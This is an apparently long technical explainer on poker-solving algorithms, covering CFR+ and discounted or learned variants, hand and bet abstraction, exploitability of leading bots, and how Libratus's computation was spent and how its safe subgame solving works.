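| Random games | $10^{-4}$ | more than 10,000 | 331 |
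| Random games | $10^{-6}$ | not reached | 4,836 |

In the random games, CFR+ needed four times as many passes to reach an accuracy of $10^{-4}$ as to reach $10^{-3}$, whereas the worst-case rate would require a hundred times as many. Its advantage over CFR therefore grew with the accuracy required, from sixfold at $10^{-3}$ to more than thirtyfold at $10^{-4}$.

### Solving limit hold'em

The largest test of CFR+ was two-player limit hold'em itself. The full game has about 360 times as many information sets as the largest simplified version that anyone had solved before. Bowling, Burch and colleagues, in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved*, report the following for the run that produced Cepheus:

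| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Machines | 200, each with 24 cores, 32 GB of memory and a 1 TB disk |
| Passes | 1,579, averaging 61 minutes |
| Time | 68.5 days |
| Computation | 900 core-years, or about 7.9 million core hours |
| Disk space | 10.9 TB |
| Remaining exploitability | 0.986 mbb/game |

Each pass took about 4,900 core hours, so the computation behind Pluribus's entire blueprint would have paid for two and a half of them.

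The researchers split the part of the game after the second betting round into 110,565 pieces, one for each combination of 63 betting sequences and 1,755 sets of board cards. One machine handled the start of the game, and the other 199 shared the pieces. On every pass, the first machine sent out the probability of reaching each piece with each pair of private cards, and the others sent back the values of those hands. This took only about a gigabyte of traffic in each direction.

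Memory was a harder problem than speed because the regrets and the average strategy, stored as four-byte numbers, would have filled 262 TB, and the machines had 6.4 TB of memory in total. The program therefore kept its numbers on disk in compressed form. It rounded them to integers and sorted the board cards and private cards so that similar hands were next to each other. It then used each value to predict the next one and stored only the errors, which were mostly small. This shrank the regrets about thirteenfold. CFR+ suits this kind of compression because it updates every number on every pass, whereas a sampling program would have to unpack scattered pieces. Reading and writing the disks added only about 5% to the running time.

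The 900 core-years also include time spent computing an average strategy that the researchers discarded. CFR's theory applies only to the average strategy, but with CFR+ the latest strategy often approaches an equilibrium too, although nobody has proved that it must. In the limit hold'em run, the average strategy was more exploitable than the latest one.

They called the game "essentially weakly solved" because a lifetime of play could not reliably tell the strategy from a perfect one. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so a worst-case opponent who never made a mistake would need an edge of about

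$$\frac{1.64\times5}{\sqrt{61{,}320{,}000}}\approx0.00105$$

big blinds per hand, or 1.05 mbb/game, to show a significant profit at the 95% level. The solution also shows that the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/game with perfect play on both sides.

It is hard to say how much CFR+ contributed to this achievement. Bowling and colleagues found that CFR+ needed "considerably less computation" than the best sampling version of CFR, but they did not say how much less, and nobody ran the older algorithm on the full game for comparison.

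### Giving early passes less weight

CFR+ discards negative regret but keeps positive regret from early passes at full weight. This slows it down in games with terrible actions, because every player starts by choosing at random, so the early regret reflects those actions.

Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a choice between three actions that pay 0, 1 and −1,000,000. On the first pass the player chooses each a third of the time and averages about −333,333. The regret is 333,333 for the action that pays 0 and 333,334 for the one that pays 1, so the player then chooses between those two almost evenly. Each further pass widens the gap between the two totals by exactly 1. The sum of their squares hardly changes, for the same reason as in the regret-matching proof, so when the total for the action that pays 0 reaches zero, the other total is about $\sqrt2\times333{,}333\approx471{,}405$.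 CFR and CFR+ need 471,407 passes to widen the gap that far.

Linear CFR weights pass $t$ by $t$, both in the regrets and in the average strategy. Pass $t$ then widens the gap by $t$ rather than 1, so the gap is $T(T+1)/2$ after $T$ passes and reaches 471,405 after about 970.

The general effect on the first pass is easy to calculate. After $T$ passes, its share of the total weight on the regrets is

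$$\frac1T\ \text{ in CFR},\qquad \frac{1}{1+2+\dots+T}=\frac{2}{T(T+1)}\ \text{ in Linear CFR}.$$

After $T=1{,}000$ passes, the first pass has one thousandth of the total weight in CFR and about two millionths in Linear CFR, roughly 500 times less. The latest pass has only about twice the weight it would have in CFR. In practice, the program multiplies its accumulated totals by $t/(t+1)$ after each pass $t$, which has the same effect and keeps the numbers from growing too large.

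Adding CFR+'s reset to Linear CFR seems an obvious next step, but the combination did worse than either method alone in Brown and Sandholm's tests. A gentler scheme, Discounted CFR, worked better. It has three adjustable settings, and they recommend the values in the last row here:

| Method | Positive regrets multiplied by | Negative regrets multiplied by | Weight of pass $t$ in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
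| CFR | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CFR+ | 1 | 0 | $t$ or $t^2$ |
| Linear CFR | $t/(t+1)$ | $t/(t+1)$ | $t$ |
| Discounted CFR | $t^{1.5}/(t^{1.5}+1)$ | $1/2$ | $t^2$ |

After 1,000 passes with these settings, positive regret from the first pass counts about 12% as much as regret from the latest pass, compared with 0.1% in Linear CFR and 100% in CFR+.

The tests used four situations from no-limit hold'em that Libratus had generated, limited to a few bet sizes, and a five-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game. Two of the poker situations had a pot of 500 chips while the players could lose up to 20,000, so a bad bet could lose far more than the pot. The other two had pots of 3,750 and 4,780. Linear CFR did particularly well with the small pots and poorly in Goofspiel, which probably has no disastrous actions. It also seemed to fall behind CFR+ in very long runs, though in practice people usually stop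 after 100 to 1,000 passes. Discounted CFR beat CFR+ in the poker situations, usually by a factor of two or three, and matched it in Goofspiel.

Brown and Sandholm also tried replacing regret matching with a rule called NormalHedge. Within Discounted CFR, NormalHedge needed fewer passes in the two small-pot situations, but each pass took five times as long, so it was slower overall.

Discounting can interfere with pruning. Pruning relies on bad actions building up very negative regret, but CFR+ resets negative regret to zero, and Discounted CFR halves it on every pass, so it never falls below $-2\Delta$. Multiplying negative regrets by $\sqrt t/(\sqrt t+1)$ instead lets them keep falling. This worked about as well as halving in the poker situations but noticeably worse in Goofspiel.

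Sampling changes the ranking of CFR variants again. CFR+'s reset and weighted average do not improve Monte Carlo CFR. One likely reason is that resetting noisy totals discards unlucky samples and keeps lucky ones, which biases the totals upwards. Linear weighting does lower exploitability. Brown and Sandholm applied it after every ten million game positions visited, rather than after every hand, and it beat plain Monte Carlo CFR in both situations they show, with the larger gain where mistakes cost most. Pluribus's training combined sampling, linear weighting and pruning, so the variant that mattered most for its computing cost was not CFR+, which had solved limit hold'em.

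### Variants since 2019

Predictive variants estimate the next pass's regret before choosing a strategy for it. They usually use the latest regret as the estimate, which means temporarily counting it twice. When Brown and Sandholm tried this in 2018, it helped Linear CFR with the small pots but hurt it with the large ones, and it made Discounted CFR worse in all four poker situations. Gabriele Farina, Christian Kroer and Tuomas Sandholm published a version for CFR+ in 2021. Later researchers added discounting to it, and in 2026 Naifeng Zhang, Stephen McAleer and Sandholm introduced schedules that change the settings during a run.

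The benefit of updating players in turn does not come only from letting player 2 see player 1's next strategy, though that is a common explanation. *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (Li and Huang, 2026) tested a variant in which player 2 sees the same new strategy but uses it only as a temporary prediction, without adding the resulting regret to the stored totals. Across 47 small matrix games, the variant ended with a median of 33 times the exploitability of updating in turn. Slightly outdated information also hurt performance, with exploitability 2.6 times as high when player 2's information was 1% old and 99% new.

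They also trace where the benefit comes from. If player 1's new strategy and player 2's old one are averaged with total weight $W$, the sum of the two exploitabilities is exactly

$$\frac{R^1+R^2-G}{W},$$

where $R^1$ and $R^2$ are the players' regrets and $G$ is the total amount by which player 1's updates improved the result against player 2's existing strategy. In matrix games, CFR+'s update rule never makes $G$ negative. In the 47 games, lower regret accounted for about 60% of the gain from alternating, measured on a logarithmic scale, and $G$ accounted for most of the rest. Why the regrets themselves are lower remains unexplained.

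Researchers have also started using language models to design CFR variants. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. They started from CFR+ and scored each version by its exploitability after 1,000 passes on four small games. The resulting method, VAD-CFR, was compared with seven human-designed methods, including Discounted CFR and the predictive variants, and had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games.

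Some of VAD-CFR's code suited only the four games used to develop it. For example, removing the component that tracks how much regrets fluctuate made exploitability about seven times as high on those four games but only 7% higher on the other fourteen. These figures exclude the highest and lowest quarters of the game results. The researchers then cut the program down to three ideas and called the result WOP-CFR. It was best on 14 of the 18 games, and its exploitability was about a quarter lower than VAD-CFR's on games not used in development.

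WOP-CFR discounts positive regrets exactly as Discounted CFR does. It multiplies negative regrets by $t^{-0.1}/(t^{-0.1}+1)$. Li and colleagues call this discount extreme, but after 1,000 passes the multiplier is 0.33, not very far from Discounted CFR's 0.5. WOP-CFR also uses a prediction that fades over time, and it leaves the first 500 passes out of the average strategy. Removing this delay from VAD-CFR did the most damage on new games, raising exploitability about a hundredfold. But 500 passes is half the length of the test runs, and a program that stopped after 300 would have no average strategy. The best delay for a longer or shorter run could be quite different.

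### Why worst-case bounds are a poor guide

Proven bounds are a poor guide to choosing among these algorithms. The known bound for CFR+ is twice as high as CFR's, and Linear CFR's is higher than CFR's by a factor of $2/\sqrt3$, or about 15%. Some other methods have bounds that fall as $1/T$ rather than $1/\sqrt T$, but CFR+ usually converges faster than $1/T$ in practice.

The bounds have to hold against any sequence of payoffs, including one an adversary picks to maximize regret. In self-play, the payoffs come from an opponent that uses the same algorithm and changes strategy gradually. The proofs also assume that every pass adds the largest possible regret at every information set, which doesn't happen in poker.

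Better proofs may not settle the matter either. In *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) point out that regret matching has the same worst-case convergence rate with and without the reset in two-player zero-sum games, although the version with the reset is typically much faster. They found the first proven gap between the two in potential games, where a single shared function tracks what every player gains by changing actions. Without the reset, regret matching can need exponentially many passes to get close to an equilibrium in these games, because the one good action has built up so much negative regret that the player takes longer and longer to return to it. Poker is a different kind of game, but CFR+ was meant to fix this same weakness.

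### Do gains on small games carry over?

The proofs don't show which of these methods is fastest, so researchers have to rely on experiments, most of which use games far smaller than hold'em. Li and colleagues needed to calculate exploitability exactly, which limited them to games with fewer than 350,000 information sets. Limit hold'em has about 40 million times as many. They also report only one run of AlphaEvolve. Every test used full passes, so the results give little indication of how the new variants would perform with sampling.

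Even among small games, the ranking of methods can reverse from one game to another. In Li and Huang's tests on Kuhn poker, a predictive method that updated both players simultaneously had a fourteenth of the final exploitability of alternating CFR+. On the larger Leduc poker, the predictive methods' final exploitability was 19 to 70 times that of alternating CFR+. In an earlier experiment, replacing regret matching with a rule called Hedge improved results in small games but worsened them in large ones.

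The benefit of updating in turn also varied with the size of the game. Compared with simultaneous updates, it reduced exploitability 119-fold on Kuhn poker and 321-fold on Leduc poker. On three versions of liar's dice with about 8,000, 51,000 and 295,000 positions, the reduction shrank from 8-fold to 5.1-fold to 3.1-fold. However, all the methods had already reached very low exploitability on the two larger versions, and three sizes of one dice game are not enough to predict the effect in poker.

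The evidence for CFR+ and the discounted variants is stronger because it includes real poker. CFR+ solved all of limit hold'em, and Discounted CFR's two- to threefold advantage was measured in situations that Libratus generated. But those situations began on the third or fourth betting round and allowed only a few bet sizes. The best direct evidence for a blueprint covering all of no-limit hold'em, which requires sampling, is the threefold gain Libratus got from pruning.

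## What is gained and lost by grouping similar hands and bets?

To get their blueprint, programs solve a smaller version of no-limit hold'em called an abstraction. It treats similar hands as one hand and allows only some bet sizes. Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus* that the program's abstraction cut the game from $10^{161}$ decision points to $10^{12}$, fewer than limit hold'em has.

Nearly all of that reduction came from grouping bets. Grouping hands had its largest effect on the last betting round, which it shrank by a factor of about 45,000, or less than five of the 149 orders of magnitude.

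### Hands that differ only in suit

Before the flop, a two and a six of spades are worth exactly as much as a two and a six of hearts, so a program loses nothing by playing them the same way. This lossless grouping reduces the 1,326 possible two-card starting hands to 169: 13 pairs, 78 unpaired hands in the same suit and 78 unpaired hands in different suits.

Once there are board cards, a program can still relabel all four suits at once without changing the game. There are 24 ways to do this, so lossless grouping can reduce the number of card combinations by at most a factor of 24. On the last round, it reduces 56 billion combinations of private and board cards to 2.4 billion.

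### Hands that are merely similar

To reduce computation further, programs have to group hands that are not equivalent, such as a king-high flush and a queen-high flush. The simplest approach is to group hands by their chance of winning, but this ignores how much that chance may change as more cards are dealt.

One hand might win half the time whatever the next card is, while another wins 90% of the time after half of the possible cards and 10% after the rest. Both win half the time on average, but the next card will make the second hand either very strong or very weak. One older method separates them by averaging the squares of their winning chances, which gives 0.25 for the first hand and 0.41 for the second.

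Later methods compare the whole distribution of future strength. They use the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one hand's distribution into the other's. Here all of the probability has to move by 0.4, so the distance is 0.4. A clustering algorithm then groups hands that are close together. Pluribus used such groups for its search during play, but for its blueprint it clustered hands by a list of poker-specific features.

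The group sizes follow from the counts that Brown and Sandholm give for the two programs:

| Round | Distinct hands | Libratus: groups | Hands per group | Pluribus: groups | Hands per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preflop | 169 | no grouping | 1 | no grouping | 1 |
| Flop | 1,286,792 | no grouping | 1 | 200 | 6,434 |
| Turn | 55,190,538 | 2.5 million | 22 | 200 | 276,000 |
| River | 2,428,287,420 | 1.25 million | 1,943 | 200 | 12.1 million |

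Pluribus's groups of hands on the river were over 6,000 times as large as Libratus's. A program needs separate numbers for every combination of betting sequence and group, and six players can produce far more betting sequences than two. Pluribus encountered about 414 million sequences during training. With 200 groups and one four-byte number for each combination, storage would take about 330 gigabytes, which is consistent with the reported memory use of under 512 gigabytes. Libratus's river grouping would have needed thousands of times more memory.

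One strategy had to cover all 6,434 situations in an average flop group. Pruning made this easier, as it had for Libratus. Brown and Sandholm say pruning helps even more with six players than with two, because good players fold most hands early and reach a smaller part of the game.

### Forgetting earlier cards

A program that remembers which group its hand was in during each earlier round has to treat every sequence of groups separately. With eight groups per round, there are 8 sequences in the first round, 64 in the second, 512 in the third and 4,096 in the fourth, called the river. Most of the memory used for the river goes towards recording how strong the hand used to be. If the program forgets its earlier groups, it can use the same memory to sort river hands into 4,096 groups by their current strength.

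Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues compared programs of both kinds in *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall*. In no-limit hold'em, the forgetful program beat a full-memory program of the same size by 327 mbb/game. It also beat a full-memory program about five times its size by 134 mbb/game, with a margin of error of at most 64. The researchers suggest that current hand strength matters most when a player faces an all-in bet. Part of the gain came from the first round, where the forgetful program had room to distinguish all 169 starting hands. In limit hold'em, forgetting alone made almost no difference.

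A small game in the same paper shows why CFR's convergence proof fails when players forget. Player 1 picks left or right and tells player 2, who can stop and lose 1 or play on. If player 2 plays on, they forget the direction and have to name it, winning 2 for a correct answer and losing 10 for a wrong one. One sensible strategy is to stop after left, play on after right, and always answer "right". If player 1 chooses at random, this strategy and its mirror image each earn 0.5 on average. But if player 2 averages the two strategies, they play on half the time after either direction and then guess, which loses 2.5 on average.

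CFR's proof relies on the average strategy's payoff being equal to the average payoff of the individual strategies. That condition does not hold in this game, which also has no equilibrium in the kind of strategy CFR computes. Libratus's abstraction still left out some of the earlier cards, as the best abstractions of the time did, because this worked better in practice.

### Choosing and rounding bets

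Choosing which bet sizes to allow is circular. Brown and Sandholm (2015) explain in *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* that it is hard to know which actions matter without solving the game, and the game is too large to solve without first leaving some actions out. In practice, they mostly copied the sizes that earlier programs used often. Pluribus's blueprint allowed between 1 and 14 raise sizes, depending on the situation. On the last two rounds, the first raise could be half the pot, the whole pot or all-in, and later raises could only be the pot or all-in.

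Opponents can bet any amount, so the program has to translate each bet into one of the sizes in its abstraction. Suppose an opponent bets 150 dollars and the abstraction contains only bets of 100 and 200. One early rule compares the real bet with each size, divides the larger number by the smaller, and picks the size with the lower ratio. Since 150/100 is 1.5 and 200/150 is about 1.33, the program treats the bet as 200.

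That gives the opponent a profitable bluff. To stop bluffs from making money, the program should call a bet of 100 half the time, a bet of 150 40% of the time and a bet of 200 a third of the time. If it treats 150 as 200, it calls only a third of the time, and a bluff earns

$$\tfrac23\times100-\tfrac13\times150\approx16.7$$

dollars on average. Rounding down to 100 has the opposite problem. The program then calls half the time, so opponents can bet 150 with their strong hands and get paid too often.

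Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009), in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, showed that always rounding to the closest bet can make a program very exploitable, and that rounding at random helps considerably. In this example, the program can get the correct calling rate by rounding down with probability $p$, where

$$\frac p2+\frac{1-p}3=\frac25.$$

This gives $p=0.4$. For a bet of $x$ times the pot between allowed sizes $A$ and $B$, the same calculation gives

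$$p=\frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}.$$

Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces* proposed the pseudo-harmonic mapping for translating bet sizes, to replace rules that had no theoretical basis. Pluribus used it on the first betting round for raises close to a size in its precomputed strategy.

Random rounding can still leave the program with the wrong pot size. If the program treats the 150-dollar bet as 200 and calls, it continues as though the pot held 500 dollars when it holds 400. Each further unusual bet can add to the error.

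### When a finer abstraction is worse

In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) found that, surprisingly, a more detailed abstraction often doesn't give a better strategy. They used Leduc hold'em, which is small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The game has six cards (two kings, two queens and two jacks), one private card per player, one board card and two betting rounds.

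In the limit version, they solved one abstraction in which neither player could tell a jack from a queen before the board card came. The resulting strategy for the first player was exploitable for 272 thousandths of a bet per hand. When both players could tell all three ranks apart, exploitability rose to 360. (Both abstractions recorded only whether the board card paired the private card.) The no-limit version gave similar results:

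| Bets allowed for both players | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| All-in | 238 |
| Pot, all-in | 373 |
| Pot, twice the pot, all-in | 255 |
| Half the pot, pot, all-in | 185 |
| Half the pot, pot, twice the pot, all-in | 94 |

Adding a pot-sized bet to the smallest abstraction made the strategy over 50% more exploitable, though the most detailed of the five abstractions still produced the best strategy.

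The reason is that each player learns to beat an opponent with the same restrictions. Take a game where player 1 chooses A or B, player 2 chooses one of four replies, and the table shows what player 1 wins:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If the abstraction contains only B and reply c, player 1 plays B and wins at least 5 in the full game. If A is added, player 1 switches to A because it wins 8 against c. But in the full game the opponent can reply to A with d, and player 1 then wins nothing.

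Restricting the opponent also caused most of the exploitability in Leduc hold'em. Exploitability was 5.7 when only the first player was restricted to betting all-in, compared with 238 when both players were. Even a strategy that could not distinguish between its possible private cards before the board card was dealt had an exploitability of only 219 when the abstraction kept all of the opponent's card information. That compares with 360 when both players could distinguish all three ranks but neither saw the full detail of the board.

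Waugh and colleagues proved that adding detail to a player's own side never increases exploitability if the opponent is unrestricted. This doesn't help much in hold'em, because leaving even one player unrestricted makes the game too large to solve. Libratus restricted the opponent less than itself by including more bet sizes for the opponent, mainly to reduce rounding errors.

It is less clear whether such reversals are common in full-size hold'em. Waugh and colleagues expected them to be, because they had not designed Leduc hold'em or its abstractions to produce reversals. But they also note that, roughly speaking, the team that solved the largest abstraction had won the computer poker competition each year. Both can be true, because a strategy can win more against ordinary opponents while becoming weaker against a perfect one.

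### How exploitable the leading programs were

To measure the damage in no-limit hold'em, Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built an opponent that looks for weaknesses. Their method, called local best response, has access to the tested program's strategy and works as follows:

1. It starts by treating every possible private hand of the program as equally likely.
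2. After each action, it multiplies the probability of every hand by how often the program would take that action with it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.
3. It estimates the value of each available action by assuming that the program may fold immediately, but that otherwise nobody bets again.
4. It takes the action with the highest estimated value.

If the pot is $P$ and there is no bet to call, the estimated value of betting $b$ is

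$$fP+(1-f)\bigl[w(P+b)-(1-w)b\bigr],$$

where $f$ is the probability that the program folds and $w$ is the chance of beating the hands it would keep.

Local best response plays legal poker, so on average it can't win more than a perfect opponent would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, up to sampling error. Lisý and Bowling tested four programs that grouped similar hands, and one that distinguished every hand but was computed using only pot-sized and all-in bets. The table shows how much local best response won against each program, in mbb/game. Hyperborean is the University of Alberta's competition program. In the last two columns, local best response only checked or called during the first two rounds.

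| Program | Fold or call only | Pot-sized and all-in bets | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| No card grouping | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

All four programs with card groupings were exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/game. Folding every hand costs 750, so against a worst-case opponent each of them would have lost over four times as much as a player who always folds. Yet Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 competition, where the top three programs' matches against each other were all decided by less than 24 mbb/game. (The winner, Baby Tartanian8, was not available for the test.)

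The true weaknesses may be even larger, because the test is crude. Against a player who always calls, a perfect opponent wins about 50 big blinds per hand, but local best response won only 34 when it could bet from the first round. It went all-in as soon as it was the favourite, instead of waiting for more cards. Going all-in too early also reduced its winnings against Hyperborean 2013 from 5,062 to 619.

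Lisý and Bowling attribute more of the exploitability to card grouping than to bet sizes. The programs' own abstractions almost always included pot-sized and all-in bets, so these bets required little or no rounding, but they were enough to expose most of the weakness. For Hyperborean 2014, adding bets outside its abstraction didn't increase its losses.

The program with no card grouping shows that rounding bets can also make a program lose heavily. A perfect opponent limited to the program's own small set of bets could win only 90 mbb/game, but an opponent using unfamiliar bet sizes won 2,403. Rounding at random reduced this only to about 1,981, with a margin of error of 224. A program must divide its memory between detail about cards and detail about bets, and neither kind of program came close to an equilibrium.

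Human opponents could not exploit these weaknesses so easily, since local best response asks the program what it would do with every possible hand.

### Learning what to group

Some more recent programs learn their abstractions. *RL-CFR* (Li, Fang and Huang, 2024) trained a neural network to choose up to three raise sizes based on the publicly visible situation, in addition to folding, calling and going all-in. For each training example, the program solved the same position twice, once with the network's sizes and once with standard raises of half the pot, the pot and twice the pot. The network's reward was the difference in expected winnings.

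They added this to their own copy of ReBeL, a program that combines neural networks with search. With learned bet sizes, the program beat the unmodified copy by 64 mbb/game over more than 600,000 hands. It also beat Slumbot by 84 mbb/game, while the unmodified copy had won by only 18. The unmodified copy was weaker than the real ReBeL, which had beaten Slumbot by 45, so the gain might be smaller for a fully trained program.

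Choosing better bet sizes can also save computation. The learned sizes beat a fixed set of six raise sizes plus all-in by 23 mbb/game and took about two thirds as long to solve. Training the networks that choose the sizes took about 30% as much computation as training the network that estimates values.

*No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces fixed groups of hands with mixtures of strategies. The program stores a limited number of shared strategies, and each hand uses a weighted average of them. A neural network, trained to predict how often hands win, draw and lose, sets the weights before CFR starts. Similar hands can then have similar but not identical strategies. For example, suppose two hands each have a pair and four cards towards a flush, but only one could also make a straight flush. Ordinary grouping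 has to either ignore this difference or separate the hands completely.

Fu and colleagues tested the method in a three-round game with a 40-card deck and one private card per player. With the same number of passes and stored strategies, it reached clearly lower exploitability than three clustering methods, including the kind that Libratus used. So far this is evidence that the method uses memory better, but not that it needs less computation, because they didn't compare running times and the network adds work to every pass. Each run took about 34 days on 32 processor threads, or 26,000 thread hours, about twice the core hours of Pluribus's entire blueprint.

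### Why search makes coarse groups good enough

Libratus and Pluribus avoided much of this problem by not playing directly from the strategies computed with their coarsest groupings. Libratus computed its play for the last two rounds during the game, and the part of its blueprint covering those rounds served only to estimate how much each hand was worth. Such an estimate can be roughly right even if the blueprint plays many individual hands badly, because errors within a group partly cancel.

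Computing a strategy during play needs far less memory than computing a blueprint before the deal, since most of the hand has already happened. The blueprint must cover 2.4 billion distinct hands on the river. Once all five board cards are face up, only 1,081 pairs of private cards remain possible, few enough to treat each one separately. Fewer bets remain too, so Pluribus's searches covered between 100 and 2,000 betting sequences, compared with 665 million in its blueprint abstraction.

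Pluribus therefore distinguished every hand on the current round and sorted hands on later rounds into 500 groups per round. It also had less need to round bets, because when an opponent chose a size missing from the search, Pluribus added that size and searched again.

Pluribus usually played the first round directly from the blueprint, so that part of the blueprint had no lossy card grouping and the most detailed set of bets. The later rounds of the blueprint could be much cruder and therefore took much less computation, but their errors could still affect play through the estimates that the search relied on.

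## What did Libratus spend 25 million core hours on?

Less than a quarter of Libratus's computation went into its blueprint. Brown and Sandholm divide the total of about 25 million core hours like this:

| Purpose | Core hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory experiments and evaluation | 13 million | 52% |
| Abstraction and blueprint | 6 million | 24% |
| Subgame solving | 3 million | 12% |
| Self-improvement | 3 million | 12% |

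More than half of the total paid for finding out what worked. Someone rebuilding Libratus from the finished design could skip most of that.

Even the smaller figures may overstate how much processing the program needed. The blueprint and the self-improvement ran on 196 nodes, which are separate computers within the Bridges supercomputer in Pittsburgh. Each node had 28 cores, but Libratus used only 14 of them. Running 196 nodes around the clock for the 20 days of the match against professionals comes to 2.6 million core hours if all 28 cores count, and 1.3 million if only 14 do. The reported 3 million is much closer to the first number, so the breakdown probably includes the idle half of each node. (In an online question session, Sandholm and Brown (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, gave 24 cores per node, so the accounts of the hardware don't fully agree.)

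Libratus used 50 nodes, or 1,400 cores, for subgame solving in each game. The four professionals each played two games at once, so the eight games and the self-improvement together needed 596 nodes, consistent with the figure of about 600 in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. If all 3 million core hours of subgame solving went into the match, Libratus used an average of 25 core hours on each of the 120,000 hands. At that rate, a test match of the same length against another program would take another 3 million core hours, and Sandholm and Brown gave the computing required as one reason for not arranging more such matches.

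### Why other accounts give 15 or 19 million

When the match began in January 2017, Sandholm said that building Libratus had taken around 15 million core hours (Feldman, 2017, *Bridges Supercomputer Used to Build AI Model for Beating Humans at Poker*). After the match, Nick Nystrom of the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center gave a figure of about 19 million, which *In major AI win, Libratus beats four top poker pros* describes as computing used throughout the tournament. *Communications of the ACM* also attributes all 25 million to computation during play and at night.

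The match can't have used that much, because 600 nodes with 28 cores each, running without a break for 20 days, supply only about 8 million core hours. Nystrom's figure equals the 13 million for experiments plus the 6 million for the blueprint in the authors' breakdown, so it may be the total before the match. Sandholm's 15 million may be an earlier count of the same work, since the researchers kept computing until the match started. But nobody has published an explanation of the difference.

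The figure of 15 million core hours has lasted longest. In 2019, Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn't Chess* still gave it as the computation Libratus used over two months to develop its strategies. If the authors' breakdown is right, at least 9 million of those core hours went on experiments rather than on the blueprint.

### What Claudico cost

Sandholm put Claudico's computation at 2 to 3 million core hours. On its 961 cores, that would have taken three to four months. Before its match, Libratus had used five to seven times as many core hours as Claudico had. The two programs ran on different supercomputers, and the newer one probably did more computation per core hour.

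In its 2015 match, Claudico lost to three of its four opponents and beat only Jason Les. Sandholm called the overall loss a statistical tie but said Claudico was certainly not better than the humans. He and his students then scrapped the program and started again. Les and Dong Kim, another of Claudico's opponents, came back to play Libratus.

### How the parts fit together

Libratus combines a blueprint, a subgame solver and a self-improver. The researchers computed the blueprint with sampling and pruning, after an optimization algorithm had chosen some of the bet sizes for the first few actions of a hand.

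On the first two rounds, Libratus normally followed the blueprint, which did not group hands in those rounds. Solving a subgame that early would have meant grouping hands to save time. From the third round on, the subgame solver chose the moves, using the blueprint's estimates of what each hand was worth. The self-improver worked in the background, taking bets that the blueprint had left out and adding replies to them.

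### Why a subgame cannot be solved alone

Brown and Sandholm explain the difficulty with a game in which only the opponent sees how a coin lands. The opponent can sell the coin, gaining 50 cents if it landed heads and losing 50 cents if it landed tails, or play on. If the opponent plays on, the program guesses how the coin landed, winning a dollar if it is right and losing a dollar if it is wrong.

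The program should guess heads a quarter of the time. If the opponent plays on, they then gain 50 cents on average with heads and lose 50 cents on average with tails, the same as if they had sold, so their overall average is zero. If the two sale prices were swapped, the program should guess heads three quarters of the time. The right way to guess therefore depends on the sale prices even when the opponent has not sold.

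Now suppose the program has a poor blueprint for this game. In the blueprint, the opponent plays on three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. The program guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, losing a dollar. An opponent who knows this can average 50 cents by selling with heads and playing on with tails.

Earlier poker programs tried to improve on a blueprint by assuming that the opponent had followed it up to that point. In the coin game, under that assumption, the coin shows heads 60% of the time when the opponent plays on, so the program always guesses heads. But the opponent can depart from the blueprint by always selling with heads and always playing on with tails. The opponent then averages 75 cents, so the change has made the program worse. Brown and Sandholm call this method unsafe subgame solving.

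### How safe solving works

Safe subgame solving gives the opponent an extra choice at the start of the subgame. In poker, it works as follows:

1. The program calculates how likely it would be to hold each hand at this point, given its own strategy so far.
2. It deals the opponent a random hand, without assuming anything about how the opponent would have played that hand earlier. It then deals itself a hand using the probabilities from the first step.
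3. The opponent looks at the hand and chooses between a fixed payment and the new subgame. The payment is what the hand was worth in the blueprint.
4. If the opponent enters the subgame, both sides play the rest of the hand, with every pair of private cards kept separate and more bet sizes than in the blueprint.
5. The program solves this whole game with CFR+, keeping track of all the opponent's possible hands at once instead of sampling them.
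6. It plays its own half of the solution and discards the opponent's half.

If the new strategy is too weak against some hand, the opponent enters the subgame with that hand and wins more than the payment. CFR+ then adjusts the program's strategy to defend against that hand. The program can always limit the opponent to the payments by playing the blueprint strategy, and the finer detail in the subgame may allow a better one.

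In the coin game, the payments are zero with heads and 50 cents with tails, the most the opponent could get in each case by playing on against the blueprint. If the program never forfeits and guesses heads 50% to 75% of the time, playing on earns the opponent no more than the payment in either case. A method called Maxmargin measures how far the opponent falls below the payment in each case and chooses the rate that makes the smaller gap as large as possible. That rate is 62.5%, which cuts the opponent's best average to 37.5 cents.

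Programmers had known about safe solving for three years before Libratus, but they did not use it in play because it lost to unsafe solving in direct matches. Brown and Sandholm say its original purpose was to save storage, since a program could keep only the values at the start of a subgame and rebuild the strategy when needed. They made two changes that improved its performance.

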